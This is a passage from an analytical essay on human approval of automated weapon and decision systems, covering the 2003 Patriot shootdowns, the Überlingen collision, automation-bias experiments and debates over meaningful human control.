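In semi-automatic mode, the order prepares the batteries for a later decision to fire, but in automatic mode, with a track already on the screen, giving the order amounts to deciding to fire. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

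Standby made that mistake easier. The two cells in the middle column are identical because a battery on standby behaves the same way in both modes, so a commander cannot tell from its inaction which mode it is in. If the launchers had been ready all along, a commander could have recognized automatic mode when the battery started to engage a track. With the launchers on standby, the difference would not show until someone ended standby, usually when a missile seemed to be on its way.

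The standby arrangement also meant that an officer could not ready a launcher without consenting to fire it. A launcher cannot fire until it is ready, so a sensible officer readies it while still deciding whether the threat is real. The order also did not name a target. A crew that approves a track must at least look at it, but the director released the launchers against whatever the computer had already classified as a missile.

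The earlier inequality assumes that the person at an approval step judges each track. Here the person did not know he was at an approval step, so the step screened out only the false tracks that happened to vanish before he gave the order.

The standby step was not necessarily worse than no step at all. With launchers ready and the mode on automatic, the battery would have fired at the same false track, probably sooner, unless an operator had stopped it. Riggs reports that Patriot radars displayed hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, and standby may have prevented launches at some of them, though nobody has published a count. Standby did harm because the commanders believed it already gave them a second look, so they did not switch to a mode in which each shot needed approval.

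The Army later built something close to that alternative. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, describes a feature called Weapon Safe that replaced the use of standby. Operators must explicitly consent to each engagement under Weapon Safe, so a commander can order launchers to ready without firing them. Standby also put a person between the computer and the missile, but that person could order launchers to ready without knowing that he was consenting to an engagement.

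### Blaming the tactical director

An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a serious mark against an officer's career, because it decided that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptors in the seconds after launch.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, under commanders who had told them the system was reliable. He also doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. According to Riggs, the crew was celebrating the destruction of a missile.

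The timing supports Hawley. White's father told reporters that the interceptors destroyed the aircraft less than 10 seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, that the launch was a mistake and that he should abort it. He was unlikely to do all this, especially as he believed a missile was about to hit his own soldiers.

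The board's case is stronger on the earlier procedure. Central Command also found that staff violated the rules for obtaining launch status. If following those rules would have made someone check the mode or the track, the violation contributed to White's death. The released summary did not identify the rules. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation had apparently led to no action by then. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished.

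### Was the machine the root cause?

Many people would draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. They would say that the computer reported a missile that did not exist and that a better-informed person would have stopped the shot, so the remedy is a better radar, more information and a stronger human check.

There is substantial technical evidence for this, but the accounts disagree about what went wrong. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, a missile-defence specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that batteries standing close together picked up one another's radar signals, and that the computers then linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft. He also blames the interceptors' homing radars, because in both shootdowns the interceptor changed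 course considerably to reach the jet. Hawley gives a similar account of White's case, in which the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead.

Central Command and Riggs's sources describe a simpler error, in which the displays labelled the jet itself as a missile. If they are right, checking the target's speed would probably have exposed the error. Riggs reports that a crew could press a tab to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone at Echo had read the data. If the track came from interference instead, the speed displayed might also have been false. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had little hope of reconstructing what the crew could have seen.

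The Post reports that agreement between the two batteries also made them and the command centre "increasingly confident" that they were all watching the same hostile missile. Suppose each battery has a 1% chance of displaying a false missile at a given moment. If the faults are independent, both will do so 1 time in 10,000. If one source of interference always affects both, they will do so 1 time in 100, and the second battery's report adds nothing to the first. The three groups that agreed about White's aircraft had much less evidence than three independent reports would have provided.

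The best support for improving the human step comes from another battery in the same battalion. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's display changed the label on the second F/A-18 from "unknown" to an enemy missile. According to Riggs, Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and they narrowly avoided shooting the aircraft down. Alpha was using the same kind of equipment on the same night, but it was farther back and had more time, whereas Echo's displays predicted a missile landing on Echo within seconds. The comparison suggests that a person who checks the data can catch this error when there is time, but it offers little evidence about what Echo's crew could have done in the seconds they had.

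The next day, Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once while Echo was out of contact with the command centre. It had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. They were apparently right, since Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. But the officers had become less willing to fire at any track without becoming better at telling missiles from jets. Holding fire would have been disastrous if one of the 15 had been a real missile with a chemical warhead, which the battalion's intelligence briefings had led it to expect.

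The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, focused mainly on equipment and design. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that data links between air defence systems were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not this war, in which friendly aircraft far outnumbered the nine missiles it engaged. The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if the system couldn't tell a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

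White would probably have survived if either the false track or the order had been missing. Because the launchers were on standby, the track could not have caused a launch without the order, and the order would have had no target without the track. It is reasonable to call the track the root cause when deciding what the manufacturer should fix, but that does not excuse the failure of the standby step, which was meant to protect aircraft from the computer's mistakes.

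People higher up also knew more than the crews did. Hawley writes that operational tests before the war had revealed Patriot's trouble classifying tracks, but that this knowledge did not reach training or procedures. Riggs cites an Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. Riggs was in a command post there when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told him they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. A general warning could have prepared batteries and pilots for the error days before anyone had to recognise it in seconds.

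### The Air Force takes over

After White's death, the Air Force barred the crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because crews facing ballistic missiles often have no time to ask. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* instead reports that commanders barred crews from placing launchers in fully automatic modes. Both measures may have been in force. Echo had authority to shoot the following day, which suggests that the Air Force's order took some time to arrive or that one of the accounts is mistaken.

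Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the withdrawal was wise, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, which Hawley calls lucky. The Air Force had some reason for the decision. Many coalition aircraft were flying and few flagged tracks were likely to be hostile, and under those conditions the earlier inequality favours human approval. But the order also applied to the unlikely case of a real missile, when there would have been no time to get approval. A rule that allowed automatic fire only at tracks confirmed by two different kinds of sensor might have dealt with both risks, though the weak data links of 2003 would have made it hard to apply.

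The Army also tried giving the decision to a better-informed group. It had concluded that two people in a van could no longer conduct engagements alone, and in 2006 it tested a larger, battalion-level coordination centre modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley reports that fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent, though he thought the crews were too poorly trained for this to be a fair test of the new arrangement. Vincennes and Gettysburg both had centres of the kind the Army was copying, so adding people and screens was never likely to be enough.

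### Hawley's dangerous middle ground

Hawley attributes these problems to Patriot's position in a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase he takes from the design theorist Donald Norman. The automation is too brittle to run without a person, but the crew spends most of its time watching a system that works, so it is badly prepared for hard cases. Control is clearly assigned when a system is fully manual or fully automatic, but in between, the person is responsible for decisions and often lacks the practice and awareness of events needed to make them.

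People can supervise an automated system too loosely or too closely. Those who are too loosely involved trust whatever the computer displays, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. Those who are "too closely on-the-loop" trust the automation too little and deny it the freedom that the situation demands. Hawley has saturation attacks in mind, but the Air Force's order also fits this description.

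The tactical director gave an active order to a machine whose state he misunderstood, so he does not fit well as either a passive monitor or someone holding the system back. Hawley treats this as a failure to integrate people with automation, and blames the nearly all-or-none automatic mode. Commanders who wanted a little more control had no proper setting for it, so they improvised with a launcher switch.

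In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. That is good evidence that he understood the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Hawley himself says that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error that will occur but are very weak at predicting how many or when.

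### Two instructions over Überlingen

A clearer case of the same problem occurred in civil aviation nine months before the Patriot shootdowns. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if two are at risk of colliding, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

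The Swiss controller responsible for the Tupolev and the Boeing was working alone at two workstations. Maintenance had disabled part of his collision warning system and his main telephone lines, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger could not reach him. When he noticed it, 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed its crew to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The controller could not see either instruction and repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

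Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision, with the Tupolev descending while the Boeing stayed level, or climbing while the Boeing descended. That protection is lost when each crew follows a different instruction, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 25 seconds from crossing, and each crew takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 25 feet per second.

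| What the crews do | Vertical distance when they cross |
|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1,000 feet |
| One follows it, one stays level | 500 feet |
| One follows it, one does the opposite | None |

A crew that does the opposite of its TCAS instruction creates more danger than one that does nothing, because it counteracts the other crew's attempt to avoid the collision. The instructions to the two crews are safe only as a pair, and a controller who does not know about them can give an order that is sensible on its own but conflicts with them.

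German investigators blamed the late order and the crew's decision to follow it, but also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an extra. An almost identical conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners 17 months earlier. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

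The new rule left the controller in charge of separating aircraft except in the last half-minute or so before a possible collision, when his information is older than the automatic system's and he can't coordinate his orders with what the other aircraft is doing. Patriot's commanders had no equivalent rule about which orders were safe to give once an automatic engagement was possible.

### The last second before the ground

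The ground-collision system on American F-16 fighters goes further and takes control of the aircraft. Its computer continually compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map. Just before the point where even an immediate recovery would fail, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and then gives control back. The pilot can override it. The US Air Force began fielding the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and was diving.

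The designers made the automatic system wait until the pilot had almost no time left. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that stepped in early would interrupt sound manoeuvres, so pilots would come to resent it and switch it off. By the last second or two, a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already, which makes inaction fairly good evidence that something is wrong. The computer therefore takes over when a human decision can add the least. Inagaki reached a similar conclusion when analysing an engine failure close to take-off speed.

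A weapon designer could copy the timing of a collision-avoidance system, and a ship's gun that fires automatically only in the last mile does roughly that. The comparison fails because a weapon system must judge who controls an object and what they intend, while a system for avoiding mountains or other airliners needs only to establish that something is in the way. A false alarm in collision avoidance usually causes an unnecessary climb, which may injure passengers who are not strapped in, while one in air defence can kill everyone aboard the aircraft. The other airliner is also cooperating, and nobody aboard it is trying to fool the sensor.

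Even the same fault affects the two systems differently. If a nearby aircraft's transponder fails, TCAS can't detect the aircraft and gives no instruction, so the crew is no worse off than without TCAS. When the Tornado's IFF failed, the lack of a reply counted towards Patriot classifying it as a missile. If Patriot crews in 2003 had followed aviation's rule of obeying the machine, they would still have shot down the Tornado and White's F/A-18, and Alpha Battery would probably have shot down the second F/A-18 as well.

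## Monitoring and approval that catch few errors

Alpha Battery's officers spared a friendly F/A-18 because they read its flight data before acting on the label on their display. An operator at the same console can fail to do this. After hours of watching a quiet screen, people lose track of what the system is doing, and when the computer then gives them a finished conclusion to approve, they often accept it without checking. In the inequality used earlier, both tendencies raise f, the share of the machine's false tracks that the person approves.

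### Long quiet watches

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why airborne radar operators missed submarines that were visible on their screens. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the rare steps that were twice as long. Within half an hour they were missing more of these double steps. An alert person could see one easily, so the problem was the length of the watch.

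Missile crews watch for long periods in which little happens. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane of the US Army described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*.

By that last minute the operator may have lost situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is in the sky, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. An operator who looks up only when an alarm sounds has to find out that an aircraft has been climbing, which someone who had followed it since take-off would already know. Finding out uses part of the time margin. If it takes 10 seconds, the crew in the earlier example of a ship under missile attack would still have 56 of its 66 seconds against the slower missile, but only 5 of its 15 against the faster one. With 5 seconds left, most people would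 probably accept the computer's assessment without checking it.

Even professional pilots can cope badly with a sudden handover. In June 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. According to Breaking Defense, the captain was about to take a nap, one co-pilot had just woken from one, and the junior co-pilot at the controls kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people aboard died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that many alerts at once made it very hard for the crew to recognise what was happening, and report a concern that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills. The crew had about four minutes between the handover and the impact, far longer than most missile crews get.

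The cases that reach the operator also tend to be the hardest. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that when designers don't know how to do something, they hand control back to the human, who may have no chance of succeeding. An operator's average skill therefore poorly predicts how well they will do at a handover.

A better machine can make these problems worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operators have when it fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

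Suppose a computer mislabels 10 friendly aircraft in every 1,000 tracks and a wary operator catches half of those errors, so 5 get through. Engineers then reduce the computer's errors to 4, but the operator comes to trust it and catches only one in ten, so 3.6 get through. The computer makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that reach the launcher falls by only 28%.

### Wrong advice under time pressure

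An automatic aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. A false "hostile" label can lead a weapon crew to engage wrongly, and a missing alarm can lead it to miss a real threat. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate these two errors and examine how people handle the first error they encounter after a run of correct performance. A crew would typically encounter a rare software fault this way, after months of correct output.

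In the 2004 paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, examined decision aids for time-critical work such as retargeting a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight. She argued that once a computer offers a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse. She recommended automating the monotonous work and keeping operators active in the decision.

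Ericka Rovira and two colleagues measured the effect in 2007. Their 18 participants had to choose targets and assign weapons to them quickly in a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task. Some automatic aids only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. Each aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

Participants decided faster with a correct aid than without one. In the 80% group, an aid's errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. In the 60% group, errors by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. Rovira and her colleagues concluded that designers who cannot guarantee a reliable recommendation should let users inspect the underlying data. The study had only 18 participants, but its advice fits the cases already described. The crew of the Vincennes needed to see whether the airliner was climbing, and Patriot crews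 needed to know a target's speed more than how the system had labelled it.

### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, went further by having a robot give random advice. Each participant saw a series of eight grey images of places, for 0.65 seconds each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

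Participants completed twelve rounds and never learned which of their answers were right. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
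| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, when the robot disagreed with participants, their final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer and their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed about 65% of their answers even when the robot was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

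This is strong evidence that people will defer to a machine whose quality they don't know, but weaker evidence that they neglect to check, because the symbol had gone and there was nothing left to check. Participants were also unsure of their first answers, with an average confidence of about 55%, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to follow an adviser you believe is better, even if you turn out to be wrong about that. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with trained people. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so the results don't show that people trust machines more than they would trust a colleague.

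Participants were less willing to give up an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. It is mildly reassuring that this made it harder for the robot to persuade them to fire than to hold fire.

### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared advice from AI with advice from humans. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

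Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They switched more often for an AI adviser than for a human one when the adviser was still in testing, but less often when the adviser was well tested. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a readiness to follow any adviser who seems competent.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The differences are fairly small, but they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without improving their judgment.

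The switching rate measures how often people changed their answers to follow advice. It includes changes to the right answer, so it doesn't show how often the advice misled them. On average, participants had got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice.

This matters for the most relevant recent study with military participants, in which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of advised rounds and the civilians in 23%. The cadets also rightly gave weight to testing, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser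 was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but accept that they have not proved it. Skill at the task may be a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets had better reason to trust their own judgment. The civilians also answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, which may account for some of the difference. If skill explains much of it, teaching crews to read radar tracks may protect them better than teaching them about AI. The cadets were students answering a survey, so their results may not apply to crews under attack.

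*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military ethical decisions, found more scepticism. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly. But people may defer to a machine without noticing. Moral judgement is also a different task from target identification, and someone who rejects a computer's advice on whether an attack is justified may still accept its identification of a dot as an F-14.

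The same habits are appearing among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software and stop to ask permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users get so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. Programmers usually have time to go back and check, whereas a missile crew facing a saturation attack would get approval requests at least as fast and have no chance to review them afterward.

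### Where people and machines do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average difference |
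|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that required a choice between options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped the people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. One research team used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

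For air defence, this implies that an approval step should help most where crews judge better than the computer. A crew that knows a friendly patrol is due back may well be better at identifying a track, but is unlikely to be better at calculating whether it is falling like a ballistic missile.

The meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter for weapons, because its results varied enormously between experiments and hardly any of the tasks resembled a missile attack. Most of the outcomes were also measures such as accuracy, which often count every mistake equally. Suppose that, over 100 tracks, a computer alone makes 5 wrongful engagements and misses 5 real attacks. With an operator, it makes 2 wrongful engagements and misses 10 attacks, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. But if a wrongful engagement does ten times as much harm as a missed attack, total harm falls from 55 units to 30. Someone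 defending a peacetime border near an airliner route might sensibly accept that loss of accuracy.

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is also how an approval step works. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two alone, but with so few results the gain could easily be due to chance.

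### How a weak check does harm

A check that catches few errors can still do harm, because it delays every shot, including those at real missiles.

Relying on an operator to catch errors can also lead the military to buy a less accurate computer. Suppose a government will tolerate 2 wrongful engagements for every 1,000 tracks. A computer working alone could make no more than 2 errors per 1,000. If officials assume that an operator will catch 80% of the errors, they can accept a computer that makes 10. But if the operator catches only 10%, 9 errors get through, more than four times as many as the government meant to allow.

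Critics of civilian AI have a similar worry. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word to mean labelling a system "human in the loop" to make it look safe. They quote Ben Green, who studies government algorithms and argues that oversight rules create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid responsibility for the harm. They also note that some rights in European data protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated processing, so adding a person can remove a safeguard even if that person does very little. A weapons rule that requires human approval without specifying what the person must be able to see would be open to the same abuse. Critics have made a similar complaint about brief approvals of AI-generated strike targets.

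When such a system fails, the person nearest to it tends to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator who had little real control absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisation behind it. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 came close to treating him this way. He gave the order, but he had not created the false track or the standby arrangement that made it dangerous.

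Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, shows that misplaced blame can harm safety as well as being unfair. In 2016 a driver died when his car failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. US road safety regulators initially cleared the company, according to Breaking Defense. After examining nearly a thousand crashes, the same agency concluded that Autopilot's design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement", as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report. The design had predictably led to inattention, so blaming drivers one at a time delayed the search for a remedy. Scharre told Breaking Defense that with a complacent operator "you have the illusion of human judgment".

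Davidovic adds that designers can weaken the check while trying to improve it. If they keep adjusting an interface until operators agree with the machine, they may only be making the machine more persuasive. An agreement rate of 99% could mean that the machine is nearly always right or that the display hides reasons for doubt. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in AI development, where companies often train models on human feedback. If tired users approve bad work, training on their approvals can make the next model produce more of it.

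### What training, staffing and displays have changed

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis offer much the same choice between approval and veto. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services use these systems.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favours decisions by the crew |
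| Identifying a track | Crews came to rely on the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors take part and can do it manually even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics found too many rote drills and too little judgement | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty |
| Best-known failure | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 |

The comparison shows that an organisation can shape how much its operators trust a machine, but not which approach is safer. Ships and land batteries work in different airspace, and nobody has published how many wrongful and missed engagements each approach would cause in the same conditions. The Navy's preference for human decisions also didn't prevent the loss of Flight 655, or of the fighter that USS Gettysburg shot down in 2024.

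Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the Aegis system aboard the Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. By the Navy's account, the system supplied accurate data, but the crew had to decide whether the aircraft was civilian. The crew therefore misread accurate data rather than overruling a correct identification.

Crews can't act on their scepticism if they have no time to check a contact. The Navy's 1991 manual warned sailors that a missing IFF reply might mean broken equipment, and advised them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if time was short and they still had no correct reply, it said they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". They were therefore told to treat a missing reply as a sign of hostility in exactly the cases where they couldn't check. More staff and more scepticism help only if the rules for the last few seconds allow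 for the same doubts.

The Army increased Patriot operators' training after 2003, though Breaking Defense reports that the increase was not enough for Hawley. He thinks operators need more expertise when a system is highly automated, because someone who has to step in must understand what the machine is doing. That training takes longer than teaching someone which button to press, so automation may not reduce the need for skilled people as much as the Army hopes.

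Changes to displays have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no significant benefit on average. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and added a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Regulators opened a new investigation into the update four months later, and the update's effect was still unclear when Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita wrote about it.

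Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they see the machine's advice or ask for it if they want it. This reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. It may not be enough for weapons, because Holbrook and colleagues' own participants had to answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed. Forming a view first seems to help mainly when people have good evidence for it.

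Looking at the raw track before the computer's label also takes time. A ship's crew with seven minutes to identify a slow drone could do it, but a crew with 15 seconds probably could not. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people before their attention fades, training them to recognise fatigue, and making them practise the skills that automation has taken over. Crews can do all of this before an attack, so it uses none of the time margin. But the evidence for these measures comes mostly from other kinds of work, and nobody has shown how many wrongful engagements they would prevent.

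### Restoring the human role or removing the step

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They argue that militaries have come to accept this as normal without openly deciding to.

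They argue that meaningful control over an engagement requires an operator who understands how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, knows enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the machine's choice instead of just trusting it. The operator should also be able to abort the attack. They want international law to make these conditions a limit on autonomous weapons. They support strict training but call it "not a panacea", because some tasks remain too fast or complex for even a well-trained person.

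The three conditions describe quite well what separated Alpha Battery and HMS Gloucester from the Vincennes, but they would be much harder to apply to every weapon. When a ship's gun engages a missile 5 seconds before impact, nobody has time to question the target it selected. Bode and Watts regard control at the moment of use as decisive and think that earlier control, such as during development, cannot replace it. A strict reading of their view could rule out automatic defences that have protected ships for decades. All their detailed cases are failures, so the cases can show how human control breaks down but not how often it works.

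The opposite remedy is to remove the approval step because the operator adds little. Lisa Porter's argument that machines must run Golden Dome without human input is consistent with this. The meta-analysis gives some support, since adding a person reduced performance where the AI alone did better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues instead suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better and leaving the rest to people. In an air defence crew, the computer might calculate trajectories while people supply information about friendly flights.

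Removing the operator doesn't make the computer more accurate. In the procurement example, a government that dropped the approval step and kept the same computer would go from 9 wrongful engagements per 1,000 tracks to 10. It would gain only the time the operator took to decide, which matters a lot against a fast missile and hardly at all against a slow drone. It would gain more by holding the computer to the standard required for working without an operator, which would cut the errors from 10 to 2. The government would also have to keep a way to halt the system after a first mistake, or a single software fault could fire every interceptor in the battery.

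## From missile defence to strikes on ground targets

Most of the evidence so far concerns missiles and aircraft in flight, but militaries now make the same argument about speed for attacks on ground targets. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Many of the targets in that war, however, were buildings, which can't react to an attack. Whether a human check does more harm than good in such attacks depends on how many of the conditions that favour automatic missile defence also apply to them.

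### Four conditions

Four facts favour automatic fire against an incoming missile. The missile's arrival sets the deadline. Few civilians are usually near the intercept, at least at sea or in space. The target's motion is strong evidence of what it is, because hardly anything else moves like a ballistic missile. The defender can also estimate the harm from waiting, based on where the missile is heading and how likely a later shot is to hit it. In the earlier inequality, these facts affect the loss from delay (k₀ − k₁), the harm of a wrongful engagement (F), the share of flagged tracks that are truly hostile (p) and the harm of a missed engagement (M).

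The US Army has made a similar distinction within air defence. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, after the 2003 shootdowns the Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This division corresponds fairly well to how the targets move. But Patriot had labelled the British Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the new rule would still have allowed the system to fire on it automatically.

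| Use | What sets the deadline | Civilians nearby | What motion reveals | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence at sea or in space | The missile's arrival | Few | Much | Fairly well known |
| Drone defence over a city | The drone's arrival | Many | Less | Varies from street to street |
| Strike on a mobile launcher | The launcher's departure | Depends on the place | Little until it fires | Uncertain |
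| Last approach of an attack drone in Ukraine | Jamming, or the target's escape | Few at the front, more in towns | Some | Often one cheap drone |
| Planned strike on a building | The attacker's plan | Often many | Nothing | Usually small |

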